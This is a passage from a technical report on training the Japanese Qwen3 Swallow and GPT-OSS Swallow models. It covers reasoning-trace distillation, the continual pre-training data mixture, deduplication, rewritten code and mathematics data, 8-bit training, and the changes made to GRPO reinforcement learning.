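Learning to reason lowered the student's scores on two benchmarks in all ten conditions. For translation into Japanese, the student scored 0.236, and the best score after SFT was 0.218. On M-IFEval-Ja, no condition matched the student's 0.563. The paper says that JamC-QA also fell in every condition, but condition 6 scored 0.438 against the student's 0.433, so it would be safer to say that SFT did not add knowledge of Japan. The worst result was in translation from Japanese to English, where the score dropped from 0.224 to 0.099 in condition 4 and 0.038 in condition 3. The usual explanation for a low score is that runs failed to finish, but hardly any did here, and the paper offers no other explanation.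 Adding conversations brought the score back to about 0.2.

### Long traces and unfinished runs

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had different strengths as teachers. When each student was trained on 500,000 English technical questions, DeepSeek-R1's student scored 12.6 points higher on AIME and 6.6 points higher on LiveCodeBench, while gpt-oss's student did better on the Japanese tests and was far more stable. The students differed in more than their teacher, because DeepSeek-R1's examples were four times as long and its student therefore trained on four times as many tokens.

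Condition 9 helps to separate the effect of trace length from that of the teacher. It used the same teacher as condition 1, gpt-oss-120b, but at high effort instead of medium. The failure rate rose from 10% to 55% on AIME and from 6% to 74% on LiveCodeBench. The AIME score still rose by 5.5 points, while LiveCodeBench fell by 9.2 and the English MT-Bench by 23. The choice of teacher cannot explain this result, but high effort changes more than trace length, since the model also rechecks its work far more often.

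Trace length does not fully explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1's traces were even longer, yet the model trained on them failed less often than condition 9 on all seven English tests. It failed more often than condition 9 on the Japanese GPQA and MATH-100.

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the failure rates on each English test. The four candidate variables were the average length of the technical examples, whether gpt-oss had written them, whether the training included conversations, and how predictable the text was to the student model. They tried all 15 combinations and kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra variables. The chosen combination included length for six of the seven tests, and in all six, longer examples went with more failures.

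The regression has only nine data points, and in five of them the technical examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and had the same average length. The longest examples were also the most predictable, so the effects of length and predictability are hard to separate. The researchers excluded condition 8 because they said it contained no traces, although it is listed as having them. It did lack a technical set, which three of the four variables describe. The direct comparison between medium and high effort is better evidence that long traces are risky, and the regression adds little to it.

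Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* Models trained by distillation looped significantly even when their teachers rarely did, mainly, they argue, because the student learns imperfectly what the teacher would do next. They also found that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, tends to repeat its errors, so it keeps choosing the same few steps. The DeepSeek-R1 and high-effort traces are full of passages that reach an answer, doubt it and start again. A student that learned to doubt its answers better than it learned when to stop would behave much as Mizuki and colleagues observed.

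Pipis and colleagues also found that larger models tend to loop less. Mizuki and colleagues tested only an 8B student, so the failure rates in the table may be too high for the 32B and 120B models.

More randomness in sampling reduces loops because it makes the model more likely to leave a repeated path. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap, since the underlying errors remain and the traces are still much longer than necessary. For most of its February 2026 tests, the Swallow team used greedy decoding, the setting in which loops are most likely. In May it switched its public leaderboard to sampling for reasoning models, partly to reduce the effect of unfinished traces, according to the Swallow Project's change log.

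### Putting traces into continual pre-training

Okazaki reports that when the model was first trained on traces during SFT, between 10% and 40% of its AIME runs failed, which is roughly the range in the table, apart from condition 9. To fix this, the team mixed examples with traces into the earlier CPT text. The failure rate then fell steadily as training went on and stayed low after SFT. Okazaki found this easier to manage than correcting the problem with reinforcement learning, where improving stability tends to reduce performance.

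It is less clear whether the timing or the amount of traces made the final recipe work, because the team changed both together, along with the type of trace. Condition 1 gave the student a little over 1 billion tokens of examples with traces, while the final recipe uses about 30 billion for a Qwen3 Swallow model, or about 15% of the CPT text. In condition 3, tripling the DeepSeek-R1 examples lowered AIME failures only from 34% to 29% and made Japanese failures more common. But those were long traces for English questions, while the final mixture has medium-effort traces in both languages.

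The same mixture also addresses the obstacle the team faced with gpt-oss and Qwen3-32B. A model that already reasons keeps seeing traces while it learns Japanese, so it is less likely to stop producing them. The Swallow Project says that it included the traces partly to preserve the original model's conversation and reasoning abilities, and that GPT-OSS Swallow could still reason at the end of CPT. Mizuki and colleagues' ten conditions provide little evidence about this case, because their student had never been a reasoning model.

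The team had at least one failed attempt before it arrived at the final recipe. The first public version of Qwen3 Swallow is v0.2, and Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026), the page for the largest model, describes v0.1 only as "a skipped version number". According to the project's main page on the models, the team built v0.1 but withheld it because it failed to reason when prompted in Japanese and sometimes left its reasoning traces unfinished.

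Both faults appear in the experiments. Training on Japanese conversations without reasoning traces produced the first, and training on long traces that the model saw only in SFT produced the second. Whether v0.1's faults had the same causes can only be guessed, because the project describes the symptoms but not the training data. The released recipe avoids both causes by including traces in its Japanese conversations and replacing DeepSeek-R1's traces with new ones that gpt-oss-120b wrote at medium effort. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had done best at contest mathematics, so reinforcement learning had to make up the difference.

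## Continual pre-training: the text, its proportions and the computing

Examples with reasoning traces make up 15% of the text the team used to continue pre-training gpt-oss and Qwen3. Okazaki gives the shares of all four kinds of text and the purpose of the Japanese and English web pages. The Swallow Project gives the purpose of the other two kinds. The token counts in the table are these shares of the totals on the model cards, 209.7 billion tokens for Qwen3 Swallow and 419.4 billion for GPT-OSS Swallow. The team usually rounds these totals to 200 and 400 billion.

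| Text | Share | Qwen3 run | GPT-OSS run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese web text | 45% | 94 billion | 189 billion | Add knowledge of Japan |
| English web text | 20% | 42 billion | 84 billion | Prevent forgetting of English |
| Mathematics and code | 20% | 42 billion | 84 billion | Maintain or improve both skills |
| Instructions with traces | 15% | 31 billion | 63 billion | Preserve conversation and reasoning |

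Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the Swallow Project's run added only about 0.6% to that. The project trained the GPT-OSS models on twice as much new text as the Qwen3 models and does not explain why. Any comparison of how much the two families learned about Japan has to account for this difference.

Both runs also included Japanese and English Wikipedia, questions and answers that gpt-oss-120b wrote from the Japanese web pages, and two collections of paired Japanese and English text, Laboro ParaCorpus and kaken-trans-ja-en. The four shares already add up to 100%, so they must include these sources. The paired text is meant to improve translation, as it did in both directions in the Llama 2 experiments.

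Most of the English text comes from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's selection of good web pages, and the rest includes Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and articles written by a language model. As with Llama 2, the English text is a substitute for the original developers' unreleased data. English web text now makes up 20% of the mixture, whereas all English text made up 10% in 2023, and much of the code, mathematics and reasoning is also in English. Okazaki compares continual pre-training with and without the reasoning traces, but the slides include no results for other proportions of the four kinds of text, so it is unclear how much the exact proportions matter.

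### From 11.6 billion pages to 69 million

The Japanese web text is version 3.2 of the Swallow Corpus. According to the Swallow Project, its pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, up to March 2025. Okazaki describes seven steps:

1. The team downloaded archive files from Common Crawl, along with a complete Japanese web corpus from the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics. The files hold each page's HTML, the code behind its layout.
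2. A quick language check discarded about 95% of the pages as probably not Japanese.
3. A program called Trafilatura extracted the readable text from the HTML.
4. fastText, a small language classifier, checked the extracted text more precisely.
5. MinHash, a method of finding near-copies, removed duplicates.
6. Rules and classifiers selected the better pages.
7. A last step cut off footers that the text extraction had missed.

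The raw corpus had 11,627,589,798 pages and about 17.3 trillion characters. Cleaning left 69,243,424 pages and 187 billion characters, or 0.6% of the pages and 1.1% of the text. Counting characters requires extracted text, so Okazaki probably took the raw figures after step 3 or 4, when most of the non-Japanese pages were already gone. If so, the last three steps removed more than 99% of the Japanese pages. Many of these must have been duplicates, since Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly.

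The cleaned corpus may be a little small for the GPT-OSS run. In the vocabulary of the first Swallow models, the 21-character opening sentence of *Snow Country* took 13 tokens. At that rate, the corpus would come to about 116 billion tokens, which is enough for the 94 billion in the Qwen3 run, but the GPT-OSS run needed up to 189 billion. This estimate is rough because the newer models have different vocabularies, but GPT-OSS Swallow was probably trained on much of its Japanese text more than once.

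Duplicates are hard to find because two copies of a news story may differ in a date or a headline. Checking every pair among 11.6 billion pages would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. MinHash avoids this by reducing each page to a short list of numbers that a program can use to estimate how much two pages overlap.

Suppose one page reads "The festival begins at noon on Sunday" and another reads "The festival begins at noon on Saturday". Each contains six pairs of neighbouring words. They have five pairs in common and seven different pairs between them, so their overlap is 5/7, or 71%. (Japanese has no spaces, so a program would typically use short runs of characters instead.)

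A hash function turns each word pair into a number that looks random but is always the same for that pair. MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each page. The two pages keep the same number if the smallest of the seven belongs to a pair they share, such as "at noon", and different numbers if it belongs to a pair on only one page, such as "on Saturday". Each of the seven pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and five of them appear on both pages, so the chance of a match is 5/7, the same as the overlap. With 100 hash functions, the two pages would match on about 71 numbers.

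The program then divides the numbers into groups and compares only pages that match on every number in at least one group. With illustrative settings of 20 groups of five numbers, the two festival pages would have a probability of 1 − (1 − (5/7)⁵)²⁰, or about 98%, of being compared. For two pages with an overlap of 20%, the probability would be under 1%. The Swallow team wrote its own program for this step, doubri, which runs on ordinary multi-core processors.

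Unique pages can still be worthless, so step 6 assesses their quality. For version 3.2, the team distilled a new classifier from GPT-OSS Safeguard 120B, OpenAI's model for sorting text according to a written policy. Running a model of that size on every page would take a huge amount of computing, so this kind of distillation uses it to label a sample of pages and trains a small classifier to predict those labels.

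The small classifier uses only n-grams, which are short runs of neighbouring words or characters. It might learn, for example, that "free shipping" counts against a page and "in the Edo period" counts in its favour. It adds up many such clues, which is fast, but it can't detect when a well-phrased page is wrong. The release pages do not give the policy, the cut-off or any scores with and without the filter. That comparison would have been useful because the team's filter for Llama 3.1 Swallow had raised knowledge scores but lowered arithmetic scores.

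### Rewriting code and mathematics

In the slides *IHPCSS2025-Kazuki-Fujii*, Swallow team member Fujii (2025) shows that an early Llama 3.1 Swallow model got worse at HumanEval, the English original of the programming benchmark JHumanEval, as it trained on openly available code. He concludes that scores are hard to raise unless the new data is better than what the base model was already trained on.

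The team therefore had a language model rewrite existing code and mathematics. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions of the two resulting datasets, SwallowCode and SwallowMath.

SwallowCode starts from the Python files in The Stack v2, a public collection. The first step discards files that do not compile, about a tenth of them. The second runs pylint, a program that checks code against common standards, and discards files that score below 7 out of 10, which removes another third. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then rewrites what is left in two passes.

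The first pass improves style, following Google's guide for Python. It gives functions and variables clearer names and states what each function does and what type of data it takes. The second pass makes each file self-contained, replaces slow algorithms and turns trivial examples into useful ones. The researchers tried combining the passes, but Llama then followed only some of the 19 instructions.

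For example, a function named "f" might calculate Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two, by calling itself twice. The first pass might rename it "fibonacci" and add a description, and the second might replace the repeated calls with a loop. For the 40th number, the original would make about 331 million calls, while the loop would take about 40 steps. Training on the rewritten file gives a model an example of a better solution to the same problem.

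To test each stage, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them Python code, and changed only that code between runs. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks. Both scores are the percentage of programs that work.

| Python code in the training text | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After removing files that do not compile | 37.9 | 31.1 |
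| After removing files with low pylint scores | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| After rewriting for style | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| After the second rewriting (SwallowCode) | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Stack-Edu, a filtered set from another group | 37.0 | 32.0 |

Filtering helped the models solve only a few more of HumanEval's 164 problems. Rewriting helped much more, and its gains appeared all five times the researchers tested the models during training. Replacing half of the style-rewritten code with the unrewritten files lowered the HumanEval score from 48.6 to 41.2, removing most of the benefit. SwallowCode also beat Stack-Edu by 10.3 points in a shorter run on Alibaba's Qwen2 7B.

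Fujii and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from better data, not from distilling Llama's ability to follow instructions, because the rewritten files contain only code. They are right about instructions, but this is still distillation in the broader sense, because an 8B model was trained on code whose new algorithms came from a 70B model.

However, rewriting lowered scores on MBPP, another Python test, by about 10 points after the first pass. MBPP asks for functions with unconventional names such as "is_Power_Of_Two", and the trained model tended to correct the name, so the test could not find the function. The researchers dropped MBPP because they thought it did not reflect the model's real ability. But a programmer whose software calls the function by the requested name would get the same error, so the lower score also reflects a real fault.

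SwallowMath is a similarly rewritten version of FineMath-4+, a collection of mathematical web pages. Llama removed headers, dates and privacy notices, filled in missing context and wrote clearer step-by-step solutions, reducing 9.6 billion tokens to 2.3 billion. In another pair of 50-billion-token runs, the model trained with the rewritten text scored 65.4% on the arithmetic test GSM8K, against 52.9% with the original. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 31.6% and 24.0%.

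Llama may have been trained on the test problems and reproduced them in the rewritten text. The researchers found no close matches between the datasets and the tests. They also tested on GSM-Plus, which was released after Llama's training data cutoff, and the score rose from 35.8 to 46.5. Because GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, this is weaker evidence against contamination than a gain on entirely new problems would be.

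These runs used mostly Japanese text, as training for a Swallow model would. A further run with 70% English text, 20% SwallowCode and 10% SwallowMath reached 58.3 on HumanEval and 70.0 on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that a large share of Japanese text may lower scores on English tests of code and mathematics. But this run also used more code than the earlier code runs and twice as much mathematics as the earlier mathematics runs, which could explain the difference.

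The 2026 models are unlikely to show gains of this size. Fujii and colleagues chose not to test on Qwen3 or gpt-oss because such models are already so good at mathematics and code that extra data brings only marginal gains. For GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow, the datasets serve mainly to preserve those skills while the models learn Japanese.

The results above are for version 1 of both datasets, but the 2026 models use version 2. Version 1 came under Meta's licence because it was generated with Llama, and the Swallow Project says it rebuilt its training data so it could release the models under Apache 2.0. Version 1's size was also a constraint, since its two datasets total 18.4 billion tokens, while the Qwen3 run uses 42 billion tokens of mathematics and code and the GPT-OSS run uses 84 billion.

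Rewriting takes a lot of computing. The first pass over the code took an estimated 23,703 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, about as much as 15 of the 50-billion-token test runs. Fujii (2025), in *合成データパイプラインを利用したSwallowProjectにおけるLLM性能向上*, estimates that generating 16 billion synthetic tokens takes about as much computing as training an 8B model on 750 billion tokens, which is 3.6 times as many as Qwen3 Swallow 8B later trained on. Because the team could not be sure that the rewritten text would help, it first produced small samples, had people check them, and scaled up only after seeing a clear improvement. The finished datasets can be reused to train any number of models.

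### Eight-bit training

Most of the computing in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, called tensors. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers are faster to multiply and move, but much less precise. In an example from Fujii's summer-school slides, 0.395264 becomes 0.394531 in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and 0.40625 in E4M3, the 8-bit format that the Swallow team used.

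E4M3 can represent positive values only from about 0.002 to 448, according to slides from the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab at the University of Tokyo. Software therefore multiplies each tensor by a scaling factor that brings its largest value to about 448, and divides by the same factor afterwards. If the largest value is 0.005, the factor is 89,600.

Using one scaling factor for a whole tensor works badly when one value is far larger than the rest. Suppose a tensor contains 0.005, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.0009, along with many other small values and a single 448. Since 448 is the largest value E4M3 can represent, the factor is 1. The small values stay at the bottom of the range, where E4M3 can represent only multiples of about 0.00195. If the four small values are in a separate block with its own factor of 89,600, they keep most of their precision.

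| Original value | One factor for the whole tensor | One factor for the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 |
| 0.003 | 0.0039 | 0.0029 |
| 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0009 |

With one scaling factor for all the values, the second value is 30% too large and the last becomes zero. Only an extreme outlier causes errors this large, because E4M3 keeps its full precision down to about 1/29,000 of the largest value. But larger models have larger tensors, which are more likely to contain such an outlier. Block scaling limits the errors to the block that contains it.

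The Swallow team had already encountered problems when using one scaling factor per tensor. In *Balancing Speed and Stability*, Fujii, Nakamura and Yokota (2024) continued training Llama 3 70B on about 100 billion tokens. Eight-bit arithmetic raised the speed from 415 to as much as 570 trillion operations per second on each processor, but the training error jumped repeatedly, and the model did worse at programming and mathematics than one trained with 16-bit numbers. Japanese question answering was hardly affected. The two models were trained on different computers, so precision may not explain the whole difference. Still, a method that weakened mathematics and code was a poor choice for a reasoning model.

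Block scaling gave up some speed for stability. In later experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B over hundreds of billions of tokens, Fujii found it 1.18 times as fast as 16-bit training, with no loss of accuracy on the tests. The Swallow Project reports a similar 20% speedup for the 2026 models, which would cut training time by about a sixth. The project used 8-bit arithmetic only in the linear layers, where the large multiplications take place.

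Another group's results make this more credible. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports up to 22% faster training, with scores usually within one or two points of the 16-bit version. However, the Swallow team's accuracy evidence comes from 8B dense models, and the release pages do not compare 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the larger models.

Halving the size of the numbers gave a speedup of only 20%. Hopper, the generation of NVIDIA processors that the team used, has no built-in support for block scaling, so software has to apply the scaling factors. According to Fujii's slides, the practical limit on Hopper is about 1.3 times the 16-bit speed.

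### The computers and the software

The team developed all five models with an allocation on ABCI 3.0, AIST's supercomputer, according to Okazaki's report on the use of that machine, *最先端AIモデルの研究開発*. The team also used TSUBAME 4.0 at Institute of Science Tokyo, but does not describe how it divided the work between the two machines.

| | ABCI 3.0 | TSUBAME 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| In service since | January 2025 | April 2024 |
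| Nodes | 766 | 240 |
| Processors per node | 8 NVIDIA H200 | 4 NVIDIA H100 |
| Memory per processor | 141 GB | 94 GB |
| Peak half-precision speed | 6.2 exaflops | 0.95 exaflops |
| List price per node-hour | 3,300 yen | 1,100 yen |

A node is one computer in the cluster, and an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The team may have paid different prices, since these are standard rates for batch jobs and the TSUBAME rate is for outside users who keep their results private. The release pages do not list the computing time or cost of training the five models.

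Training GPT-OSS Swallow 120B takes more memory than a single ABCI node has. As a rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store each parameter along with the information it uses to update it. The model's 116.8 billion parameters therefore need about 1,900 GB, while a node has 1,128 GB. The software must split the model across several nodes and keep them synchronised.

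The team trained Qwen3 Swallow with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and GPT-OSS Swallow with NVIDIA's NeMo. Both used a context length (the most text the model handles at once) of 32,768 tokens. The release pages refer to a blog post for training details. The closest match in Fujii's *Publications* is an article on training gpt-oss with NeMo from about November 2025, before the release.

In that article, Fujii explains that gpt-oss was hard to train because of a small change to attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model uses each earlier token. Normally the weights on the earlier tokens add up to 1, so if there are two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/2. OpenAI added a learned number to the denominator of this calculation, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. If the added number were as large as each token's own term, each token would get 1/3, and the weights would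 add up to 2/3.

The change takes a few lines in a simple program, but large-scale training depends on highly optimised attention software. The versions NVIDIA supplied for gpt-oss did not support the change for long texts split across processors, which limited training to about 8,192 tokens at a time, a quarter of what the team wanted. Fujii solved the problem by installing a newer version of one NVIDIA library, changing how the processors exchange data, and then replacing a second library because the supplied version, 9.13.0, was one minor update too old. Four processors could then share each 32,768-token text.

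Fujii also had to write a recipe for full training, because NVIDIA's documentation covered only LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most of a model unchanged. NVIDIA's code for tracking token positions differed from the standard public version of gpt-oss, so he had to correct it.

The example settings in Fujii's recipe are 25,000 steps, each with 256 texts of 32,768 tokens. That makes 209.7 billion tokens, exactly the total for Qwen3 Swallow and half the total for GPT-OSS Swallow. The match suggests that the final runs used similar settings, though Fujii does not present these as the real ones. In his summer-school slides, he estimates that maintaining software like this took a third of the time spent on the Swallow Project.

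## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and what each stage added

After CPT, the models could hold a conversation and write reasoning traces. The team then ran two smaller stages, SFT mainly to improve conversation and RLVR to raise scores on hard science, mathematics and programming problems. Fujii says the aim for the Qwen3 models was to show that the team's post-training could match the quality of Alibaba's.

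### Supervised fine-tuning on familiar examples

The Swallow Project fine-tuned the GPT-OSS models on 1.1 million examples: about 300,000 conversations in Japanese, 300,000 in English, and 500,000 questions in science, mathematics and programming. The team left out conversations that contained personal information.

The two larger Qwen3 models also trained on 1.1 million examples, but the 8B trained on 2.1 million, according to the Swallow Project's page for the 32B. That page lists the same 600,000 or so conversations for all three sizes, so the 8B's extra million examples were presumably technical questions. The project does not explain why the smallest model got more.

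Okazaki's slides give the sizes as 210M and 110M examples, a hundred times as many. The slides probably use M by mistake for 万, the Japanese unit for ten thousand, since 2.1 million is written 210万. The larger figure is also implausible because, at about 2,000 tokens each, 210 million examples would total 420 billion tokens, twice the whole CPT run for Qwen3 Swallow.

The 1.1 million examples contain about 1.8 billion tokens, based on Okazaki's average lengths. The models had already trained on far more tokens from the same two collections during CPT, and Okazaki attributes SFT's small improvement to this overlap. SFT helped much more in Mizuki and colleagues' experiments, but their student model had never trained on a reasoning trace. The released models had made most of that kind of gain before SFT.

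SFT did change the proportions, because every example was now a request with a trace and a reply.

### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

For RLVR, the team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

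Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model attempts the asymptote problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 5, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the other six less likely.

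If seven of the eight answers were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong one would have −2.65. The rarer result always gets the larger weight, so the model learns most from its occasional successes on hard problems and its occasional mistakes on easy ones.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem or to a pointless remark. The method separates the two over thousands of answers, because a useful step, such as factoring a denominator correctly, will appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, while pointless remarks will appear about equally in both.

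Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give the quantity that GRPO maximises, averaged over problems:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

Here G is the number of answers in the group and |yᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 11%, the ratio is 1.1.

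The clip function limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a token in a correct answer adds nothing more to J once its ratio passes 1.2, so training stops raising its probability. For a token in a wrong answer, training stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. Earlier methods also needed a second model to predict how well an answer would do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation that model would need.

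### The changes to GRPO, and the faults they address

The team made five changes to this method, all proposed by other groups. Two, Clip-Higher and Dynamic Sampling, come from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO.

Clip-Higher raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged, because the upper limit restricts rare tokens most. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% in one batch, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. An unusual step that leads to correct answers therefore becomes more common only slowly, and the model's answers grow more alike. With a limit of 1.28, a token that started at 1% could reach about 12% after ten batches, compared with 6% under the old limit.

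When answers become too similar, all eight in a group may be correct or all eight wrong. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the GRPO update. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will produce eight correct answers in 43% of groups, and the computing used for those groups is wasted. Dynamic Sampling discards all-correct and all-wrong groups and tries more problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. This requires more generation, but every problem in the batch then contributes to the update.

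Truncated Importance Sampling (TIS) corrects for a mismatch between the program that generates answers and the program that trains the model. The two round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, but GRPO treats these probabilities as identical. TIS multiplies each token's contribution by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. If the generating program gives a token 50% and the training program gives it 40%, the weight is 0.8. If they give 0.1% and 1% respectively, the ratio is 10, but a cap of, say, 2 keeps that token from dominating the update.

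TIS does not always work. Nohara and colleagues tried it on a 1.5B model in BF16, and training broke down in both attempts. They then switched to FP16, another 16-bit format that is more precise but covers a narrower range. This removed much of the mismatch, and training was stable without TIS. The Swallow Project's pages do not give the number format it used for reinforcement learning.

Nohara and colleagues also found that the mismatch grew when they reused answers. In a trial on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they generated answers to 512 problems at a time and made 16 updates from each batch. Answers became shorter and mathematics scores fell. Training was stable with one update per batch of 64 problems. In that setting, the model has not changed since it generated the answers, so the ratio ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clip-Higher could therefore have affected Swallow's training only if the team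 made several updates per batch, and the model cards do not give the number of updates.

The fourth change was to remove the KL term, which the original GRPO uses to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, in this case the SFT model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 20% to 60% contributes ln 3, or about 1.1. The penalty protects existing skills, but it also hinders a model that has to change a lot to reason better. It also adds computation, because a second copy of the model has to process every answer. For GPT-OSS Swallow 120B, that copy would have another 116.8 billion parameters.

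Without the penalty, losing skills that mathematics problems do not require, such as writing a polite email in Japanese, does not lower the model's reward. Any such loss was probably small, since scores for translation and knowledge of Japan barely changed during reinforcement learning, at least in the 8B model.

The last change, Routing Replay, applies only to the three MoE models. gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses four experts per token. When the fourth- and fifth-ranked experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can lead the generating program to select one and the training program the other. The token then passes through different parameters in each program, and its probability may change far more than it would from rounding alone. According to *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, a page in the manual for the model-training toolkit SWIFT, such differences can make training collapse.

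Routing Replay records which experts processed each token and reuses them during training. One version, R2, takes the record from the training program's own earlier pass over the answer. R3, or Rollout Routing Replay, takes it from the program that generated the answer, so it also removes the mismatch between the two programs. The Swallow Project says it used R3 for Qwen3 Swallow. For GPT-OSS Swallow, it says only "Routing Replay" but describes the same matching of experts between training and inference. Okazaki reports that the method was effective.

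### The problems, the reward and the length limit

The reinforcement learning problems came from Dolci-Think-RL-7B, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. The team used only mathematics problems that it had checked for licensing issues. It does not mention translating them, so this training was probably mostly in English.

The reward depended only on the final answer, so good Japanese, clear explanations and short traces did not increase it. This makes the reward hard to cheat, since a model cannot improve its score by sounding confident, but it also limits training to problems with a single answer that a program can check.

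During reinforcement learning, each answer could have up to 24,576 tokens, including the trace. A trace still unfinished at this limit had no final answer and so received no reward. If other answers in the group were correct, the unfinished one had a negative advantage, and training made it less likely. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages endless traces to some extent. The project's February tests allowed 32,768 tokens, a third more than in training.

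GRPO weakens the per-token correction for long wrong answers. It divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as a token in a wrong answer of 2,000. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group of answers, which gives every token the same weight. The Swallow Project lists two of DAPO's changes but not this one.

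Nohara and colleagues compared the two ways of averaging. GRPO's version was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers grew much longer than correct ones, but stable on a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason by distillation. They attribute the difference to how much answers to the same problem varied in length. The standard deviation of answer length was 110% of the mean for the Qwen3 model and 45% for the distilled model. The Swallow models also learned from a teacher's traces before reinforcement learning, so they are closer to the distilled model.

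### The 8B model, stage by stage

The Swallow Project tested Qwen3 Swallow 8B after each stage and compared the results with those of its starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a set of university-level exam questions and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, both in English.

| Stage | Where scores mainly rose |
|---|---|
| CPT | Almost everywhere, including JamC-QA, translation, AIME and LiveCodeBench |
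| SFT | MMLU-ProX, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH-100 and MATH-500 |
| Reinforcement learning | Japanese GPQA, AIME and LiveCodeBench |

Knowledge of Japan came from CPT. The JamC-QA score hardly changed in the next two stages, unsurprisingly, since SFT reused examples from CPT and the reinforcement learning was all mathematics. Changing the language of the reasoning traces does not seem to add such knowledge either. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026), a model trained to reason in Japanese did worse than the baseline models on questions about Japanese culture.

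Translation scores also stayed about the same after CPT. In Mizuki and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every version of SFT lowered the score for translation into Japanese. Putting traces into CPT may have prevented that loss, or the loss may have occurred during CPT and been hidden by the gain from paired Japanese and English text.

The gains from CPT in mathematics and programming are harder to interpret. As with Mizuki and colleagues' student model, part of the improvement probably comes from learning to present answers in a form the test software can read. The CPT text also included examples like those in the SFT set. The comparison measures what each stage added in this order, but it cannot separate the contribution of the traces from that of the web pages, mathematics and code.

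Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mainly raised scores on exam questions, science and mathematics, although its stated purpose was to improve conversation. The project suggests this is because those tests resemble the technical half of the SFT data. The 8B model's results may also exaggerate the effect, because it trained on about a million more examples than the other models.

Reinforcement learning raised scores on the hardest tests. Okazaki reports that the traces became longer and AIME scores rose markedly. LiveCodeBench scores also rose, which is more surprising because this stage trained the model only on mathematics. The gain put the 8B model ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on that test. Okazaki thinks the technical examples in CPT may have prepared the model to apply the planning and checking skills it gained in mathematics to programming.

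That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning may have made the model finish more of its traces. An unfinished trace that produces no program scores zero, so finishing more of them would raise the programming score even if the programs were no better. The effect is probably limited, since Okazaki reports that failures were already low after CPT and SFT. Comparing scores only on the problems that both versions finished would help show whether the programs themselves improved.

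The evidence that the gain extends to science is weaker. The project mentions the Japanese GPQA but not the English original, which has the same questions. If the model had become better at scientific reasoning in general, both scores should have risen. In February, the project also gave the models only one attempt at each GPQA and AIME question. It increased this to four in May because the tests have so few questions that chance can affect the scores.

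The other four models may have improved differently. Those that started from gpt-oss or Qwen3-32B had already been through reinforcement learning at OpenAI or Alibaba, so some of their later gains may have come from regaining abilities lost during CPT. The Swallow Project says that in GPT-OSS Swallow it "minimized" the damage CPT often causes to mathematics and programming, then used reinforcement learning to match or pass the original models, which suggests there was some damage to repair. It reports that the finished models beat their starting models on AIME by 23.3 points for the 20B and 15.0 for the 120B, but those figures combine the effects of all three stages.

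### Did reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

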